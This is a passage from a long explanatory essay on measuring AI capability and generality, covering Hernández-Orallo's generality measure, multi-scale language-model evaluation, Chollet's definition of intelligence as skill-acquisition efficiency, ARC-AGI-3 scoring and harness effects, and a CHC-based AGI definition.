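- Ψ (capital psi) is the agent's capability, in the same units as difficulty.

An agent that solves every item up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has a capability of 5, the area under its curve, regardless of which items the testers choose. Its average score depends on that choice. The agent scores 90 percent if 90 of 100 items are easier than difficulty 5, and 10 percent if only 10 are.

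Generality depends on where the successes lie. The calculation starts with a quantity called the first moment, which counts successes on hard items more heavily:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. If the agent solves everything up to its limit and nothing beyond it, its successes are spaced evenly from 0 to Ψ, so their average difficulty is exactly half of Ψ. Twice the average minus Ψ is then zero. In any other case the difference is above zero, and it grows as successes move from easy items to hard ones. Multiplying the difference by Ψ and taking the square root gives the spread S, and generality is one divided by the spread:

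$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

When the rate at which an agent's success declines with difficulty follows a bell curve, the spread S equals the standard deviation of that curve. Capability can then be thought of as the average difficulty at which the agent starts to fail, and spread as the uncertainty about that difficulty.

### Three agents with the same capability

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Agent A solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder. Agent B solves half the items at every difficulty. Agent C solves only the items above 5. All three have a capability of 5 and would score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of items at each difficulty.

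| Agent | M | Average difficulty of successes | 2M − Ψ² | Spread S | Generality 1/S | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything up to 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 25 − 25 = 0 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| B: half at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 50 − 25 = 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C: only what lies above 5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 75 − 25 = 50 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column puts generality on a fixed scale, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use to compare tests with different units of difficulty. If *q* is the highest difficulty considered, a flat curve like B's has a squared spread of Ψ(*q* − Ψ), and the worst possible curve, like C's, has twice that. The printed formula is

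$$\gamma = -\sqrt{\frac{S^2 - \Psi(q-\Psi)}{2\Psi(q-\Psi) - \Psi(q-\Psi)}}$$

For agent A the fraction is (0 − 25)/(50 − 25) = −1, which has no real square root. The same problem arises for every agent with a smaller spread than a flat curve, which includes most agents. Since the stated range runs from −1 to +1, the formula seems to need a signed root, which takes the square root of the fraction's absolute value and then restores the sign. Agent A then gets +1, as it should.

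The signed root makes small departures from a flat curve look larger. An agent with a normalised generality of 0.31 has a squared spread only about a tenth of the way from a flat curve to a perfect one, because 0.31² is about 0.10.

Normalised generality also depends on where the scale stops. Suppose the testers extend it to 20, and agent B fails all the new items. Its capability and spread are still 5, but the squared spread of a flat curve is now 5 × 15 = 75. The fraction becomes (25 − 75)/75, and B's normalised generality rises from 0 to +0.82, although the agent hasn't changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues advise using a range wide enough for every agent to pass the easiest items and fail the hardest, but that advice leaves the number of impossible items open. Normalised scores from tests with different ranges are therefore hard to compare.

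### A chatbot can know every subject and score low

Suppose that agent B is a chatbot and that the items come equally from ten subjects, including law, medicine and arithmetic. It answers half the questions in every subject, so it is very broad in the ordinary sense. But its normalised generality is 0, because it fails trivial questions as often as hard ones.

An arithmetic program that solves every sum up to difficulty 5 has a normalised generality of +1 if the testers give it only sums. That may seem like a simple mistake in choosing the test. But the program still beats the chatbot if it takes the full ten-subject test and fails the other nine subjects completely:

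| System and test | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, ten subjects | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Arithmetic program, sums only | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Arithmetic program, ten subjects | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.73 |

The program's narrowness shows in its capability, which falls from 5 to 0.5 on the ten-subject test. Its generality remains high because its few successes are still all on fairly easy items. Capability on a mixed test is therefore a better guide than generality to how many subjects a system covers, and a separate curve for each subject is the best guide.

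Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' own data include very narrow systems with high generality scores. The twelve programs at the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship had a mean normalised generality of 0.73, though they only needed to play chess. The winner, Zappa, beat every opponent except Fute, which drew with Zappa but lost to everyone else and came last. The measure is designed to catch this kind of failure, where a strong player slips up against its easiest opponent.

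The DeepMind matrix and this measure therefore reveal different weaknesses. The matrix classifies systems by how many kinds of task they can do at a given level. Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality depends on whether a system that succeeds at hard items also succeeds at easy ones, which matters to anyone who relies on the system.

### Mazes, letters, images and flowers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, other animals and machines. All the tests covered skills the agents already had. Measuring the ability to acquire new skills would require tasks graded by how much training and prior skill they need, which the researchers left for later work.

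| Test | Who took it | Basis of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elithorn's mazes | 496 people | features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | people, macaques, 6 types of neural network | distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | number of scents | 0.28 | 0.16 |
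| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | disagreement among similar flowers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | the same 419 | depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The last column bears on Spearman's law of diminishing returns, an old hypothesis that general ability matters less among people who score highly on measures of intelligence. Restated in terms of capability and generality, the law predicts that more capable agents will be less general, so the correlation should be negative. It is clearly negative only in the first iris study. This is evidence against the restated law, but the original law concerns patterns across a group, so one could be true without the other.

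The 496 participants in the maze test were all human, and each solved 23 puzzles by finding a route that collected as many dots as possible. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated, with a coefficient of 0.03. Sixty-six people, about 13 percent, did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some may have used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as always heading for the nearest reward. A standard factor analysis of the same results found no dominant factor, and no factor explained more than about 12 percent of the variance. Yet some individuals were very general, which the factor analysis could not reveal because it describes the group.

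In the letter-series test, people and programs worked out the missing letters in a sequence. The researchers based difficulty on Levin's Kt, a variant of the Kolmogorov complexity in Legg and Hutter's formula that also counts computing time. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed such progressions but failed simple ones that didn't. Among the 48 people, the more capable tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36.

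Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that the test's design alone might have produced the 0.92 correlation between capability and generality in object recognition. Viewers saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. The range of difficulties was narrow, so a capable viewer's curve stayed high and then ended abruptly at the edge of the test, which looks like high generality. The data were also group averages, with 1,472 people in one group and five macaques in another. Later in the paper, the researchers nevertheless use the correlation to support the idea that limited resources push capability and generality up together. Their initial caution seems safer. A more robust finding is that people and macaques, but none of the networks, were right more than 60 percent of the time on all the easiest images.

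The iris results depend strongly on the choice of difficulty measure. The classifiers are programs that sort 150 flowers into three species from the size of their petals and sepals. Under one measure, a flower is difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belong to another species. The other measure is the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. With the same flowers and the same classifier answers, switching from the first measure to the second changed the correlation from −0.32 to 0.11. The most capable classifier was a neural network under the first measure and a linear discriminant under the second. The most general classifier also changed.

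A low generality score can therefore mean either that the agent is erratic or that the difficulty measure doesn't suit it. The ten rats had to tell a new scent from up to 72 old ones, and most did about equally well however many scents they had to remember. They may have been erratic, or the number of scents may not be what makes the task hard for a rat. Similarly, an AI model that fails items people find trivial may be consistent on some other scale of difficulty that nobody has yet found.

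Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the machines of the time. Most of their examples support this, but in an older benchmark comparing people with simple programs that learn from rewards, the two groups had similar capability and the programs were more general.

### Eighteen scales for language models

Large language models made uneven performance across difficulty levels a practical problem. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Hernández-Orallo and others examined language models that fail at easy tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe how models of those years might solve extremely challenging college-level mathematics and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. On a single scale of mathematical difficulty, such a model would partly resemble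 agent C.

Hernández-Orallo and 25 colleagues wrote *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the final version of which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The paper replaces the single measure of difficulty with 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5 and above. For example, in a well-known puzzle, people must say where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may be at level 4 for modelling minds but at level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

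The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks. They compared a sample of its ratings with the agreed ratings of five people, and agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. They then tested 15 language models on the whole set and drew 18 curves for each. As in 2021, the area under a curve is the model's ability on the corresponding scale. An ability of 4 means the model should get about half of the items at level 4 right, provided no other demand is higher.

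These abilities don't change with the mix of items in the way that average scores do. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 62 percent on 3,785 items that mainly demanded knowledge of natural science, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if testers repeated the 699 hardest of those items 500 times, the average would fall below 40 percent, but the ability would still be 4.3.

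The scales can also explain why one model does well on some mathematics tests and badly on others. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logic and 4.2 in abstraction. It scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions whose typical problem requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0. On the hard version of OlymMATH, where some demands reach 4 or 5, it scored 13.3 percent. It scored 59.1 percent on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8 percent on the easy version of OlymMATH, although GPQA requires less reasoning. GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, so a low score can be mistaken for poor reasoning.

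Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mixture throughout the 20 benchmarks. A good test of an ability should include a wide range of levels for that ability and make few demands on others, but none of the benchmarks did both. MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation but mostly tests whether a model can find the right details in a long passage. The models' knowledge depended mainly on their size, while training them to reason step by step improved their logic and, less predictably, their modelling of other minds. The researchers' *ADELE technical blog* applies these findings to the dispute over whether AI can reason and concludes that it can, but only up to a level that varies by model.

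The general scales do not produce a single generality score, and one based on their fitted curves would be hard to interpret. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used an agent's results without smoothing them, and criticised other methods for assuming that success falls as difficulty rises. Zhou and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each model's results and fix it close to zero at level 20. The curve can't rise as difficulty increases, so it would hide an agent like C. Fitting the results this way makes abilities easier to estimate, but it obscures the failures on easy items that the earlier measure was built to expose.

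The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has since used the scales to follow progress over time. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, its analysis of 21 models, finds that at least one has passed level 5 on every scale. For most areas of knowledge, level 5 means graduate education or beyond. The lab also used 183 questions from an international school test to estimate where a good student of 13 or 14 would fall. Language models reached that student's level between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales where the comparison was possible. Peter Romero and colleagues have tried to mark the level of the world's whole population, adults and children, on the scales, but the lab considers that extrapolation too fragile to use for now.

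Scores above 5 are uncertain because the test has no items above level 5. These scores are extrapolated from a curve fitted to a model's results on easier items, which it answers very reliably. The test is also text-only and doesn't allow tools, and the data don't include Anthropic's Claude models.

The lab raises another problem that matters more for judging danger. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences such as mathematics but only 1 in natural sciences, and it gets a question that needs level 4 in the first and level 3 in the second. It will probably fail because its ability in natural sciences is too low. But the method assigns each question to the domain where its demand is highest, so the failure lowers the formal sciences score and doesn't count against natural sciences. A very uneven model may therefore look more even than it is, and the method is likely to underestimate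 its greatest strength, which could be the dangerous one.

### Are general agents more predictable?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues claim that general agents are more predictable. For perfectly general agents, which have a normalised generality of +1, this follows from the definition. If such an agent solves one task, it also solves every easier one, so anyone who knows its capability and a task's difficulty can predict whether it will solve the task. If two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

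The claim is less straightforward for other agents. Whether agent B will solve an item is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but agent C is as predictable as agent A, because it always fails below 5 and always succeeds above it. Predictability is lowest in the middle of the generality scale and rises towards both ends. The claim still seems right from 0 to +1, and the flaw is small in practice because the mean was above zero in every study and few real systems are likely to resemble C.

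A harder requirement is to know a task's difficulty before the agent tries it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this is possible for language models by training a simple statistical program to predict whether a given model would get an item right, using only the item's ratings on the general scales. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to an item the model passed than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does knowing only the model's average score. The program averaged 0.84 on items like those it had trained on, 0.81 on entirely new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The team also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the full text of each question, and it reached 0.79 on the new tasks.

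These results support part of the claim. Difficulty, measured on several scales, does help to predict success, even on unfamiliar tasks. But at 0.75, the program still ranks the pair wrongly one time in four. The study also doesn't compare more general models with less general ones, so it can't show that generality makes a model predictable. The most predictable model was GPT-4o, at 0.88, and small models were less predictable. GPT-4o had also rated the items, but its ratings don't seem to explain this result, because it was also the easiest to predict with the two methods that didn't use them.

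The predictions could be worse for dangerous tasks. The test items are questions with known answers, but nobody can be sure what an attack that has never been carried out would demand. Its difficulty also can't be rated by how often others fail if no one has tried it.

### General but limited systems

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope their measure may lead to safer systems that are still general, with limited resources keeping their capability low. Such a system would be like agent A, but its limit would be lower, so it could reliably do a wide range of simple things but nothing hard.

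The idea of a general system with low capability is coherent, because the formulas allow that combination. But they also allow generality to stay the same as capability rises, and in nearly all the experiments more capable agents were no less general. So a general design does not by itself keep a system weak. A developer would have to limit the system's capability and then maintain that limit, because tools, memory or extra computing time could later raise it.

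A limit on difficulty also protects people only if dangerous tasks are harder than useful ones. That may be true of designing a new pathogen but is unlikely to be true of fraud, since a convincing scam email is no harder to write than a polite business letter.

A series of easy steps can also accomplish something difficult. Suppose an attack needs 50 steps, all below the system's limit. A system with an independent 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step will complete all 50 about once in 200 attempts. A perfectly general system will complete them every time if someone gives it the plan. In this case, the reliability that makes a general system safer to use also makes it more useful to an attacker.

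Zhou and colleagues treat the length of a task as a separate scale for a related reason. Ten simple additions in a row require no more numerical skill than one, but they give more chances to make a mistake. Level 5 on that scale is at least 16 hours of work for a competent person. The Policy Lab estimates that at least one of its 21 language models has already passed that level. A system limited to simple steps would therefore also need a limit on how many it can take.

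## Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to learn

Hernández-Orallo's team tested skills that people, rats and programs already had, and left the measurement of learning for later. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and treats the skills themselves as its product. By this standard, a system could excel at a thousand tasks and have almost no intelligence if its developers had prepared it for each one.

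### How developers can buy skill

People have to learn chess, and they can use the same ability to learn many other things, so skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers wrote the program to play chess. Chollet credits the intelligence to the engineers, who could have worked on a different problem, and compares the finished program to a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

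Developers can "buy" skill at a known task in two ways, by building in knowledge or by adding training data. Chollet's example of the second is a program that stores every situation it meets along with the right response, and answers a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited examples, which a video game can generate, this program could reach any level of play. But it would be no better at dealing with unfamiliar situations than it was at the start, because that ability depends only on its rule for deciding which stored situation is nearest.

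OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It beat top human players, though only in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Testing more tasks does not solve the problem, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare a system for each one. High scores on many tasks may then show only that the preparation was thorough. DeepMind's general column partly addresses this by including the ability to learn new skills.

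### Four degrees of generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet asks whose earlier ones. A situation may be new to the system but familiar to the developer, who has built in a way of dealing with it. The more demanding test, which he calls developer-aware generalisation, uses situations that neither has met before. He then describes four degrees:

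| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | only cases with no uncertainty | a noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | new cases of a known task, after many examples | a classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks, without more human help | a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
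| Extreme | entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | people |

In 2019 Chollet placed deep-learning systems at the local degree of generalisation and thought that arguably no AI had reached the broad degree. He reserves "generality" for extreme generalisation across the tasks within human experience. He thinks even human ability has a limited range. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place all agents on one absolute scale. He argues that any measure needs a stated range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only practical choice.

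The four degrees form a scale that, like other such scales, combines how unfamiliar a situation is with how wide a range of tasks it comes from. A system might adapt at once to a completely new kind of puzzle but be unable to adapt to anything except puzzles. Chollet's formula treats unfamiliarity and range separately.

### Intelligence as a rate of learning

For one task and one course of training, the formula multiplies the skill reached by the difficulty of generalising, then divides by what the system knew beforehand plus what it learned from. In slightly simplified notation, the whole measure is

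$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

- *T* is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks over which the formula takes an average.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω (omega) is the value someone places on solving it.
- *C* is a curriculum, one course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p* is its probability. A system that often fails to learn scores lower because these probabilities add up to less than 1.
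- *P* stands for priors, the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains before training.
- *E* is experience, the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up and expressed as a share of the same solution.
- *G* is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution still missing from the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

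Chollet's text describes *G* as the share that these two "explain", but his equation, which fits the rest of his account, gives the share they leave unexplained. *P*, *E* and *G* all depend on the length of the shortest possible program, as Legg and Hutter's weights do, so nobody can calculate them exactly either.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game to the same standard, and let value times skill be 1 for both. Both start with 20 percent of the solution built in, and the lessons contain the other 80 percent. The quick learner absorbs everything the first time, so its experience is 0.8. The slow learner needs the same lessons many times, and information it has not yet absorbed counts again with each repetition, so its experience is 3.8. The simplest program that can handle the practice hands lacks half the solution, so *G* is 0.5 for both.

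The quick learner scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 and the slow one 0.5/(0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125. A card tournament would rank them equal, but on Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent. Two more systems can play just as well and score nothing:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
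| Program with the solution written in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memoriser trained on every possible hand | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published a test alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what some developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with simple counting and geometry. Relying only on this knowledge limits the advantage of prior knowledge, the small number of examples limits experience, and a hidden set of puzzles makes it harder for developers to prepare.

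These controls worked for several years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by searching combinations of hand-written operations. A 2024 entry reached 53.5 percent. The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and that year's winner solved 24 percent.

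The foundation now believes that leading language models became skilled at both tests by training on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. The tests were designed to rule out this way of gaining skill, but apparently did not. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model had encountered ARC material, though it can't show how much of its score came from that.

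The third version, released in March 2026, uses games instead of still puzzles. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time, using up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes a click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer what counts as winning, and plan. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The 110 private games are harder and deliberately different in kind.

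The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. For level *l*, let *h* be the human number of actions and *a* the system's. The level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

A system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The human number comes from the upper-median player among those who finished the level, for example the third best of five. Later levels count for more: in a game with *n* levels of which the system completes the first *k*, the game score is

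$$\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

where a level the system fails has a score of zero. Suppose a system matches the human number on the first three of five levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 percent. The first fraction prevents very efficient play on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones. The total score is the average over all the games.

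The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is based on tests in which ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person would not finish all the games or score 100 percent on efficiency. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

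### From below 1 percent to 99.9 percent

According to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model at the March launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 percent. In July, ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5 listed a score of 30.16 percent. On September 3, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, both on the 55 "semi-private" games that the foundation uses for commercial models.

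The two scores come from different harnesses, the software around a model that passes it information, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

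| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with its reasoning effort set to none in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 percent, which is still eight times as high.

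### Whether memory and tools should count

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

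The foundation had reasons for keeping its harness simple. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the top system in a 2025 preview of the test, StochasticGoose, used a fairly simple neural network and learned by trial and error. It scored 12.58 percent, far more than any leading language model at the 2026 launch, though on different games. Specialised harnesses can also raise scores sharply. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a harness and 97.1 percent with one built by researchers at Duke. In another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes such gains to human intelligence built into the harness, in line with Chollet's argument that developers can give a system skill without giving it the ability to learn.

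That objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, because memory and summaries are useful in almost any long task and contain no hints about a particular game. Human testers also kept their memories between moves, so the adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing a model's learning with a person's. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to succeed in the Standard harness, but it now reports both scores.

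The input format may also matter, since people see a picture while the models receive each frame as text. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the Duke result that reading the frames is not what holds models back, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that "Perception, Not Planning" governs results on the test. The Duke result shows that Opus 4.6 could read one game well enough to win it with the harness, but it doesn't show the same for the game where the model scored 0 both with and without the harness.

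In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. Chollet's formula separates an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces, and Astra's maze solver is a literal example of one. A tool that a system builds after meeting a new problem is evidence that the system can learn, but if a developer who had studied the games supplied the same tool, it would be evidence of the developer's learning.

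### A saturated test and an unproven AGI

OpenAI claimed at the launch that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning it had reached the top of the scale. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize agrees with much of the first claim. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead of AI in action efficiency, but says Astra has passed human parity on this measure.

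But ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as a system that could learn every skill people can learn, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 samples a small part of that range because it consists of turn-based games with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. The foundation had also said at the test's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI.

A sceptic could call this moving the goalposts, especially since *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". In 2019 Chollet answered the same complaint about chess by saying that critics had confused a skill with the process that produces it. That answer doesn't justify discounting Astra's result, because the test was built to measure the process. The narrow range of tasks is a better reason for withholding the name. Chollet had already argued in 2019 that skill at a task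 demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills "across a broad range of tasks".

The test also leaves out part of Chollet's definition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the number of actions reflects only the experience a system gains inside a game. Chollet's formula also divides by what the system knew beforehand. Two models that finish a level in ten actions get the same score even if one of them has practised on a million similar games. Private games with unfamiliar mechanics reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra gives no estimate of the model's relevant prior training.

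Reasoning doesn't count toward the score either, however long it takes. Astra learned from fewer actions than people did, but its maximum-effort run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### A third axis

Learning efficiency is arguably a better definition of breadth, because it covers tasks that nobody has listed. If a system could learn any human skill as quickly as a person can, it would soon become broad in the ordinary sense too.

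Breadth and learning efficiency can still vary independently. Suppose one system can do 90 of 100 tasks but can't learn any more, while another can do only 10 but can learn each of the rest in a day. The first is much broader today, but the second will overtake it in less than three months. Chollet's formula also treats breadth and learning efficiency separately. It averages over the scope, so a system that learns ten card games can tie with one that learns every human profession equally efficiently. He recommends fixing the range of tasks (breadth) and the level of skill (depth) before comparing systems, which leaves learning efficiency as a third axis.

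Someone assessing danger needs all three. A program with every step of a cyberattack written in would score zero on Chollet's measure but could still shut down a hospital. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when only performing the task matters, as it does for the hospital. Learning efficiency affects how long a safety assessment stays valid, because a system that lacked one step of an attack when tested might soon learn it. Learning from a few actions also helps an intruder on a live network, who may have only a few attempts before someone notices. An attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the network can manage with a slow learner.

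## Tests that report a profile of abilities

DeepMind's matrix puts every general system in one column, whether the system is equally good at everything or excels at mathematics but can't remember yesterday's conversation. Two teams have since proposed replacing that column with an ability profile, a set of ten separate scores, one for each mental ability. Unless the scores are added together, a profile can show what a system is good at as well as how many things it can do.

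### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the breadth and depth of that person's abilities. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and his 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

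Hendrycks and his co-authors take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests for people now follow. The theory grew out of a century of factor analysis, in which psychologists give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. It has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how the AGI definition uses this theory. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of the co-authors of the definition, lists 16 broad abilities. The definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones and builds ten domains from the rest.

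Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to reward breadth. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
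| Mathematics | solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | summarise the ending of a story shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
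| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of these tasks are easy for people, so the profile can reveal weaknesses that harder benchmarks miss. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics but none for visual reasoning, musical judgement or avoiding invented facts.

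Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of issuing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can write suitable questions and grade a system by hand, and the researchers accept that different graders may reach different totals. A company can't easily train a model on questions that nobody has written yet, but letting graders write their own questions also makes their scores hard to compare.

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, and another 13 from mathematics and reasoning. Neither form of long-term memory improved, and neither did speed. Progress in these three domains would have to begin soon for the total to reach 100 within about four years, the date given by extending a straight line through the two totals.

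### Missing scores for 2026

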